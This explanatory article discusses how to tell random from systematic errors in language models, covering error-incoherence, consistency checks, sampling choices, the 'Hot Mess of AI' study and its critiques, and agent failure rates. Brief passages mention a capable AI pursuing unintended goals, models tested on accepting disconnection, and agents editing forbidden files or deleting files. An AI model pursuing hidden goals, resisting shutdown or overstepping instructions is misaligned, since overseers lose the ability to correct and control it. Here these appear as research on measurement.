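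error = average of (1 − score)² = 1 − p

statistical bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = average of (score − p)² = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to the first, since (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions. Model A always fails the same 30 questions and passes the other 70. Its error is 0.30, but its score on a given question never changes, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. Model B fails every question 30% of the time. Its error is also 0.30, but its squared statistical bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

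An ordinary score sheet would show 70% for both models. Taking the most common answer from five runs would cut Model B's error rate to about 16%, or lower if its wrong answers differed from run to run, but would not reduce Model A's.

Hägele and colleagues apply the same calculation to SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. They ran each task 30 times and recorded whether the resulting code passed or failed each automatic test. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a related formula based on probabilities. They report that different versions of the decomposition give similar results.

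Model B's 0.09 arises even though its errors are pure chance, because no score can go above 1. Random slips can therefore only pull the average down, which leaves some statistical bias even where there is no faulty rule. Another convention compares the *most common* answer with the correct one, which gives Model B a statistical bias of zero. But on a question where the most common answer is wrong, variation helps by producing an occasional correct answer. The variance then has to be subtracted and can no longer be a share of the total, so Hägele and colleagues do not calculate error-incoherence that way.

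Error-incoherence is also tricky to compare between models because it can rise simply when a model becomes more accurate. On a single question scored right or wrong, it equals p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is just p, the success rate. If Model B improved from 70% to 90% on every question, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, even if its remaining mistakes were of the same kind as before.

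A high error-incoherence also doesn't mean that the wrong answers have no pattern. Take the chatbot that answers the disease question with "2" in 70% of runs, "95" in 20% and various other numbers in 10%. It has the same success rate as Model B and therefore the same error-incoherence, 0.70, but two thirds of its errors are "95", the answer that base-rate neglect predicts. The formula measures how consistently the model fails, so someone still has to read the wrong answers to see what pattern they follow, if any.

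Random errors can also look patterned. A model that always fails a four-option question gets an error-incoherence of 0, whether it always picks the same wrong option or scatters its picks over all three. Scoring every option separately, with a target of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, shows some of the difference. Each wrong pick has a squared error of 2, 1 from the correct option and 1 from the option the model chose. If the model always picks the same wrong option, the variance is 0. If it picks the three wrong options equally often, the variance is 2/3, and error-incoherence is 1/3.

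### What the evaluator averages over

Whether an error counts as statistical bias or variance depends on what the evaluator varied between answers. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another with the same meaning.

| Answers included | Error | Statistical bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording only | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
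| Second wording only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Both wordings, pooled | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who resampled only one wording would not notice that how often the model errs depends on the wording. They would conclude from the first wording that the model makes rare, random slips, or from the second that it consistently gets the problem wrong.

Pooling the wordings also hides the effect by counting it as noise. The average score is 0.5, and each wording's score lies 0.4 away from it, so the wording contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the pooled variance of 0.25. Only the remaining 0.09 comes from random draws. The 0.16 is not really noise, because anyone who knows which wording the model received can predict which way its score will go. It is a framing effect, meaning that the answer changes with the wording even though the problem stays the same. Psychologists count framing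 effects among the standard examples of human irrationality. If the evaluator treats the wording as known, variance is 0.09 out of an error of 0.50, and error-incoherence drops from 0.50 to 0.18.

Published studies differ in how they collect repeated answers. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question by running it three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it. Their variance therefore includes any effect of the examples. On SWE-bench, they repeated the same task, so the variance there includes only differences between runs.

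Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into a share due to the questions and a share due to changes in their wording. Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models (models anyone can download) they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each version of each question only once, so wording's share also includes any variation between runs of identical text. They therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

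Messing finds a much smaller effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four phrasings and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Messing's figure concerns the uncertainty in a model's average score, where a question that a new phrasing turns wrong can offset one that it turns right. Romanou and colleagues count each of those changes. They also used typos and stray punctuation, which harmed performance more than paraphrasing did in most models. Counting the changed answers is more relevant to understanding how a model reasons.

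The clean way to tell random errors from patterned ones is to measure each source of variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that does this for models' cultural leanings. Each model answers a question ten times in one fixed wording, to measure the noise between runs. It then answers 30 variants of the question, made by combining three tones with ten persona descriptions, with the temperature at zero. If refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, the run-to-run noise counts as undefined, because a model that always refused would otherwise look perfectly stable.

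An evaluator who runs each prompt only once can easily mistake random variation between responses for an effect of the prompt's wording. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), between 10% and 34% of the variance in creative tasks came from the same model responding differently to the same prompt. The share may well be lower on problems with one right answer, since creative tasks invite variety.

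### Checks that need no answer key

The measures so far require someone to know the right answer. For questions nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election four years from now, an evaluator can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If the model gives a 60% chance that a party will win and a 60% chance that it will not, at least one figure must be wrong.

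*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks based on the rules of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Two phrasings of one claim should receive the same probability. If one event implies another, it cannot be more likely than the other. The most demanding checks involve conditional probabilities. For instance, the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both.

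To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against them and calculate the profit that the trader can lock in whatever happens. If the model gives a claim the probability p and its negation the probability q, this guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 yield about 0.0001, and forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 yield about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues record a failure. The measure is stricter near certainty, where the same gap yields a larger profit. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but they yield nearly 0.06.

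OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was one of several models tested. On questions from two forecasting websites, it failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 27% of the implication checks. On questions written from news articles, it failed 52%, 53% and 18%, respectively.

o1-mini failed almost as often when the second question only paraphrased the first, so these rates alone do not show that it misunderstands negation. Much of the inconsistency may come from forecasts that shift whenever the wording changes, or even from one run to the next. To find out, an evaluator could ask the model about the claim and its negation 30 times each and average the forecasts for each. If the two averages still added up to 1.15, chance could not explain the gap, and if the total was above 1 on most topics, the error would also have a consistent direction.

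An evaluator can check choices in a similar way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice, and a person who instead prefers juice to tea has intransitive preferences. Paleka and colleagues mention intransitive preferences as a subject for future work. Here too, an evaluator can easily mistake noise for irrationality. A model that chose by coin flip in all three comparisons would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time. A model with a sensible ranking that slipped in 10% of its choices would do so 9% of the time. The evaluator needs to repeat each comparison, with the two drinks in both orders, and see whether the *majority* choices form a circle, because independent slips in a minority of choices cannot produce one.

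Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass the checks on negation and paraphrase. Across the models they tested, inconsistency on the conditional-probability check correlated with inaccurate forecasts, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did worse on negation tended, if anything, to forecast better. They tested few models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

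In one experiment, adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another improved their results on the checks used in the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. A developer could train a model to satisfy a few rules of probability without making it better at predicting what will happen.

### How many questions and how many runs

Small samples make errors look more systematic than they are. If an evaluator runs each question only once, the measured variance is zero, because a single score cannot differ from its own average, and every error looks systematic. With three runs per question and no correction to the formulas, Model B's variance will come out at about 0.14 instead of 0.21, and its error-incoherence at 0.47 instead of 0.70. With 30 runs, its error-incoherence will be 0.68. For squared error, statisticians correct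 the shortfall by dividing by one less than the number of runs when they calculate the variance.

Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 samples per question. To check whether this was enough, they took 100 samples from the model o3-mini on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and recalculated their measures using fewer of them. The estimates for the whole test settled at around 30 samples, but those for a single question did not necessarily settle by then. If a model answers a question correctly in 21 of 30 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. If it makes no mistakes in ten runs, it might still fail a quarter of the time.

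More runs are no substitute for more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a sample from all the questions that might have been on it. With n questions and K runs of each,

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the second term, the within-question variance. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Messing likewise found that asking each MMLU question three times was a poor use of a fixed budget for getting an accurate average. An evaluator who wants to separate chance from pattern still needs repeated runs, because one run per question isn't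 enough to estimate the within-question variance.

Running 50 rewordings of each of ten puzzles 20 times would produce 10,000 answers, but they would still cover only ten puzzles. A model that has trouble with one puzzle will probably have trouble with most of its rewordings. Miller shows how much this can matter using DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score.

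It helps to compare each lure item with its own control, since the two will be about equally hard in other respects. Wang applies the same idea to pairs of models on the 164 programming problems that Jones and Steinhardt used. With one run per problem, the smallest difference an ordinary comparison can detect is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

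Error bars usually leave out the variation caused by the evaluator's choices. When answers are free text, a second language model often judges them, such as by deciding whether a response matches the lure. Messing found that in a safety test with three such judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Adding questions does not reduce this part of the error. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and wording.

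Testing for many patterns at once creates false positives. Psychologists have named dozens of cognitive biases, and an evaluator might test a model for 20 of them, accepting any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the tests were independent, a model with none of these biases would still have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one positive result. Running them on ten such models would mean 200 tests and about ten false positives. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The evaluator should also retest any surprising result on new items.

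Picking among prompts is just as serious a problem. Messing cites a study of research that uses language models to label data, in which 31% of the hypotheses tested led to wrong conclusions under some choices of model and prompt. Someone who chose the model and prompt deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the one with the biggest bias is also selecting a result, perhaps without meaning to.

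### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation, because this can turn randomness within questions into differences between them. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. The average score stays the same, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

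Temperature zero can mislead someone looking for systematic errors, because it can make random errors look systematic. Suppose Model B, which fails each of its 100 questions 30% of the time, answers each with a single token. At temperature zero, it would get all 100 right. A model that failed each question 51% of the time would get all 100 wrong and have an error-incoherence of 0, as if it held a firm but mistaken belief on every question. Temperature zero also exaggerates the effect of wording when the model is nearly evenly split between answers. A rephrasing that lowered the chance of a correct answer from 51% to 49% would change the model's answer from right to wrong.

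Some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure made accuracy scores at that setting vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Messing adds that when models write out their reasoning, always taking the most likely token can also commit them to an early choice that does not represent their usual answers.

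Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on a test of reasoning about computer code. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, but most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8. An error-incoherence figure therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature, and the most useful temperature to test is the one people will use.

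For questions with one-token answers, Miller suggests using the model's probability of a correct answer instead of resampling, if the developer gives access to it. This does not work for a reasoning model, because its answer depends on thousands of tokens sampled before it.

### What each test can and cannot establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one prompt | How often the model fails on that exact text | Whether it would fail on another wording of the same problem |
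| Changing the wording or option order | Whether the answer depends on features that should not matter | Why it does, or how much of the change is chance if each version has only one run |
| New items with the same structure | Whether the failure extends beyond a familiar puzzle | Whether the model holds a faulty rule or has a limitation that produces the same answers |
| Control items without the lure | Whether the lure causes the failure, rather than general difficulty | Whether the model understood the lure item as the evaluator intended |
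| Counting which wrong answers occur | Whether errors lean towards the predicted one | Whether a different rule that predicts the same answer is responsible |
| Error-incoherence | What share of the error varies between runs, under the conditions tested | Whether the errors that vary have a pattern |
| Consistency checks | That at least one of a set of answers is wrong, without an answer key | Which answer is wrong, or whether consistent answers are true |
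| One run at temperature zero | What the model does at that setting | Whether the answer was a near-tie or a strong tendency |

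## The view that AI errors are mostly isolated lapses

If a model solves a problem in 21 runs out of 30, it evidently can solve it, so its nine failures probably don't come from a missing skill. The simplest explanation is chance, perhaps an unlucky token early in the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The view that AI errors are mostly isolated lapses holds that capable models usually go wrong in this way.

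People act on this view whenever they ask a chatbot to try again. A second attempt helps most when someone can check the result, as a programmer can by running the code. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.8% of the time. When nobody can check the result, taking the most common answer from several runs still helps, as long as the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

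The view resembles Cohen's defence of human reason, which treated every mistake as a performance error, but it is a weaker claim and easier to test. Its defenders can accept that some errors are systematic, as long as most are not. They also have evidence that Cohen lacked, because they can resample a model to see whether it gets the same problem right on another attempt. One success is weak evidence of ability, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but 21 successes in 30 would be very hard to explain as guessing.

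### The hot mess hypothesis

The most direct evidence comes from *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It tests co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. "Hot mess" is slang for someone chaotic and self-defeating.

The hypothesis challenges a common worry in AI safety that a very capable system might consistently pursue a goal its makers never intended. If more intelligent systems behave less coherently, their failures would be more likely to resemble industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

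Sohl-Dickstein's original evidence was a survey of 15 people, which Hägele and colleagues describe in an appendix. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals would explain their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The pattern also held separately among living creatures, AI models and organisations.

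The impressions of 11 people are weak evidence about intelligence in general. The ranking may also reflect how hard it is to understand an intelligent entity's goals. A tapeworm's goals are easy to identify, but a government might have a consistent plan that outsiders can't see.

### How the study measured errors

Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measure called error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. They tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They did the research in summer 2025, when these models were near the frontier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

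The models answered GPQA's science questions and 5,700 of MMLU's general knowledge questions. They worked as agents on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each attempt was limited to an hour or 250 messages. The models also answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to every question.

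On the science questions, the three commercial models could also express doubt by assigning a probability to each option instead of choosing one. A model that rated two options equally likely could then give each 50% on every run, which would count as consistent. If it had to choose one letter, the same uncertainty could look like random error.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers divided the questions into equal groups by how much the models wrote before answering. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve, although the larger ones were more accurate. On the programming tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started lowest and climbed fastest in o3-mini, while o4-mini started higher and climbed more slowly.

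The safety results are more mixed. Hägele and colleagues plot the multiple-choice results only for the question sets that showed noticeable trends, so those plots may make the pattern look more general than it is. For the open-ended versions, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the answers spread. With a few exceptions, the spread grew as the reasoning got longer.

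Difficulty could explain much of this. Models write more on questions they find hard, and they were less accurate on the questions with the longest reasoning. The researchers therefore also compared each model's runs on the same question, splitting them into those with more than the median amount of reasoning and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

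Since both halves contain the same questions, the second comparison rules out the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. On some questions, a short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of the four. A model that begins with an uncertain line of reasoning might also write more because it is uncertain, and then choose almost any option.

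Another of the study's experiments suggests that length is a symptom. Users can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. When the researchers raised the budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused the scatter, a larger budget should have increased it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes.

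They looked for signs of such correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA but rose with it on MMLU, which may mean the word marks excessive doubt as often as useful correction.

### The mixed effect of model size

Under Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis, larger, more capable models should make less consistent errors. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about length. On MMLU, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Results were similar for Google's Gemma 3 models, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

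On the hardest questions, the larger models made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes varied between runs. This happened because both the statistical bias and the variance in their answers shrank, but the variance shrank more slowly.

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which they knew exactly what the goal was. They trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. At each step, the program moves a fixed distance in the steepest downward direction. The networks read the current position as a string of digits and wrote the next step as digits, much as a language model writes text.

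The researchers trained the networks on 20,000 of the program's journeys. They then started each network at 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps, using its own predictions to work out each new position. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As network size increased, the average finishing point approached the bottom faster than the spread around that average shrank. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

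This result provides little evidence about isolated lapses, because the networks' choices were not random. They always picked the most likely digit, so a network that started twice from the same point would end in the same place. The variance came from differences between starting points. An error that someone could predict from the starting point is more like a framing effect than a slip.

### What averaging removes

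To test averaging, the researchers used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities within groups of answers, then compared ten non-overlapping groups of the same size, for group sizes up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while statistical bias stayed the same.

The effect is large for a model whose errors are random. For Model B, which fails every question 30% of the time, averaging the score over 32 runs would reduce its variance from 0.21 to about 0.007, its total error from 0.30 to about 0.10, and its error-incoherence from 0.70 to 0.07.

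Averages of independent answers always vary less than single answers, whatever caused the errors, so the fall in variance is not in itself evidence that o4-mini's errors were mostly lapses. The error that remains after averaging is the informative part, because more runs would not remove it.

Averaging is also least practical on long tasks, where the lapse view has its strongest evidence. An agent changes things as it works, such as by deleting files or sending emails, and Hägele and colleagues point out that people usually can't undo those changes and let the agent try again. A company can't send a customer 30 different replies and average them, though a programmer can run 30 copies of an agent on separate copies of some code and keep the best result.

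### Objections and the authors' replies

The original version of the study called its measure "incoherence", and critics objected to the word. In ordinary usage, an incoherent person contradicts himself or can't stick to a plan. A model that erred at random on one question in a thousand would have an error-incoherence of 0.999 despite seeming almost perfectly reliable, while one that gave the same absurd answer every time would score 0.

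In online replies, Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused readers. They said they had measured only how consistent a model's errors are across samples, not how few errors it makes or how well the errors within a single piece of work fit together. They also agreed that some of their wording had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead and describes the effect of model size as "experiment dependent". The revised blog post reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

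A related objection is that a share of error doesn't show how large the total error is. Hägele and colleagues answer that they care mainly about what errors look like, and that total error falls as models improve anyway. This is a fair answer if the question is whether errors are random or patterned, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a model.

A high error-incoherence can also hide consistent faults. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, always fails ten of them and fails each of the others 5% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.79, so most of its error is variance. But if the ten questions it always fails concern drug doses for children, those failures may matter more than all the random ones.

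Other critics argued that error-incoherence groups failures with different causes. An agent told not to change a certain file might change it three hours later, perhaps because the instruction had too little influence after thousands of intervening tokens. Another agent might delete a file without checking whether anyone was using it. A third might check everything and still resolve a conflict between two instructions badly. Any of these failures could occur in some runs and not others, so all of them could count as variance.

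An evaluator could separate some of these causes by changing the task. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts should help the first agent, and a prompt to check for other users should help the second. If repeating the instruction reliably prevented the error, the first agent would have a systematic weakness in long tasks, even though nobody could predict which runs would fail. An agent can therefore have high error-incoherence and still have a predictable fault. Hägele and colleagues agree that more work is needed to describe complicated incoherent behaviour in natural settings.

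The last objection is that being unable to do something differs from being disposed to do something else. The smallest networks in the artificial test missed the bottom of the bowl because they could not calculate the steps accurately. They had no rival goal, so the fall in statistical bias with size does not show that larger models acquire better goals. One author replied that inability can itself produce a disposition, and that trends measured across model sizes have been a better guide to future models than thought experiments.

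That reply defends the study as a way of forecasting, but it doesn't separate missing knowledge from bad reasoning. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong in all 30 runs because it lacks a fact adds to the statistical bias just as a model that reasons badly every time does. So even an error-incoherence of 0 would not show that a model was systematically irrational.

### A second look at the data

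In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data behind the claims about model size. They found that the study's main formula has an odd property when a model answers with a single letter. Let g be the share of runs that give the right answer and m the share that give the most common answer. The formula then reduces, very nearly, to

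error-incoherence = (1 − m) / (1 − g)

If the most common answer is the right one, m and g are equal and error-incoherence is 1, however rarely the model slips. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

| How the nine answers were split | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |
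| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the options | 0.940 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but one gets the highest possible score and the other a very low one. Over a whole test, the measure tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues conclude that this alone could produce the reported rise with model size. The formula based on squared error has the same problem, since it also tends to rise with accuracy.

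Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures to the same answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. One was the lapse rate, which is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. The other three measured how much the answers varied, regardless of which was correct. On both the hardest fifth of MMLU and GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

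Larger models therefore lapse less often, even on hard questions. The two sets of results are compatible, because lapses could still make up a growing share of larger models' errors if consistent mistakes disappear faster than lapses do. But the original study is not evidence that larger models are more erratic.

This criticism does less to weaken the link with reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions with long reasoning, which should tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the rise. If a model answers 100 easy questions perfectly but the key is wrong for three of them, the model will appear to make the same three errors every time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. Such mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors on easy questions than on hard ones. They would not explain the comparison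 within questions, because both halves use the same key.

### Inconsistency in newer models

Varied answers are not always errors. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model might vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference among the options. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o was asked to choose between people of different nationalities and took a neutral option every time it was offered one. Without that option, its choices may have varied only because it had to pick someone. The same could be true of Claude Sonnet 4, which switched between two answers on almost every run when Hägele and colleagues asked it about being disconnected. They chose that example because it was among the most variable in the set.

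To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously better answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 16, then sorted each set of answers into groups, separating two answers only if no single agent could sincerely hold both positions.

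The 16 models hardly ever contradicted themselves. Each took the same position in all 20 runs on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. On average, their answers to a question were equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions, where 1 means complete agreement.

This counts against the view that newer models constantly make random errors. If these models are wrong about a short, clear question, they will usually be wrong in the same way on every run. But the test did not score whether the answers were right, and it turned reasoning off or kept it low in all the models that had it. It therefore doesn't settle what happens when a reasoning model works on a long, hard problem, which is the case where Hägele and colleagues have the best evidence.

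A smaller experiment offers the lapse view some support. Graham and colleagues asked models 20 factual questions, each worded in three ways, for example with praise or blame for the model. One question was about a positive test for a rare disease, and another was about whether black is due after eight reds at roulette. When a model's answers varied appreciably, repeated runs of the same wording accounted for several times as much of the variation as changes in wording did. The standard models hardly varied at all, so most of these cases involved models that the researchers had retrained on narrow and often harmful material.

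On other tasks, newer evidence points to patterned errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models worked on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring reduced the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the answers stayed consistent overall. Wrong answers were more repeatable with some types of model reasoning than with others.

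In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models predicted when scientific advances would become public. Every model tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Averaging more forecasts from the same model would make its prediction steadier but still too late.

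### A constant rate of failure

The lapse view can be used to make a numerical prediction about long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a slip that ruins the task in every minute of work, regardless of what the task is or how much of it is done. The agent would then fail more often at longer tasks even without following a faulty rule, because it would have more opportunities to slip.

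Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model to explain results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. He measures the length of a task by how long a human takes to do it. If an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of length h, its chance of success at a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

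A constant failure rate can arise when a task consists of many steps that must all succeed. Ord thinks the fit with METR's data suggests that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that noticed and fixed its mistakes would not fail the whole task every time it made one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides figures to compare with the prediction. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it reaches 80%. If failures occur at a constant rate,

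80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × 50% horizon

The prediction worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Under his model, Claude had about a 1.2% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

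The assumption of a constant failure rate worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent therefore succeeded on about 80% of 27-minute tasks, where a constant rate predicts 94%, so it failed about three times as often as predicted on these fairly short tasks.

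METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, cannot settle the matter. METR estimates its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so any ratio between the two horizons would also be unreliable.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the model:

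success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model he examined, mostly around 0.6, while the value for humans was about 0.37. Better agents failed less at every stage, but k changed little as models improved.

If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which gives 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to 27 minutes, but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to that of humans, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspects noise may be responsible, since there is little data on any single model.

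### Whether failures cluster on certain tasks

A falling rate of failure has two natural explanations, which have different implications for the lapse view. Agents may make most of their fatal errors early in a task, perhaps by choosing the wrong approach. If that choice is largely random, a new attempt could easily succeed. Alternatively, some tasks may be much harder for agents than their length suggests. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that even if the rate were constant within each task, mixing easy and hard tasks would make the overall rate appear to fall, because the tasks on which an agent goes longest without failing are mostly the easy ones.

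A simple mixture of two kinds of task can reproduce the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Its success rate would be about 80% on tasks that take 27 minutes and 50% on tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. At the longer length, it would fail almost every task of the first kind, and those tasks would account for about four fifths of its failures.

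The published horizons alone can't show whether this is what happened, but repeated attempts at the same tasks could. If the agent made five attempts at each of a set of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, and had an even chance on every task, it would succeed at least once on 97% of them. In the mixture, that figure would be only about 60%, because the agent would keep failing the same tasks.

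## The view that AI systems share human cognitive biases

One suggestion is that when AI systems keep failing the same tasks, they fail in the ways people do. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on the answers that people preferred, so mistakes common among the writers and raters should also appear in the models.

Suppose people who have just read a high number tend to write high estimates. A model trained on their writing learns to predict a high estimate after a high number, and that prediction becomes its answer when a user asks for an estimate. Training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency if the raters make the same mistake. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists both human text and human raters among the causes of cognitive biases in models.

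If this argument is right, models' errors should be biased in the same direction as people's, even on new problems. This isn't guaranteed, because human writing also includes statistics textbooks and decades of commentary on puzzles like the Linda problem. A model could learn the mistake from some of its training text and the correction from the rest, so experiments are needed to determine which it learned.

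### The first experiments

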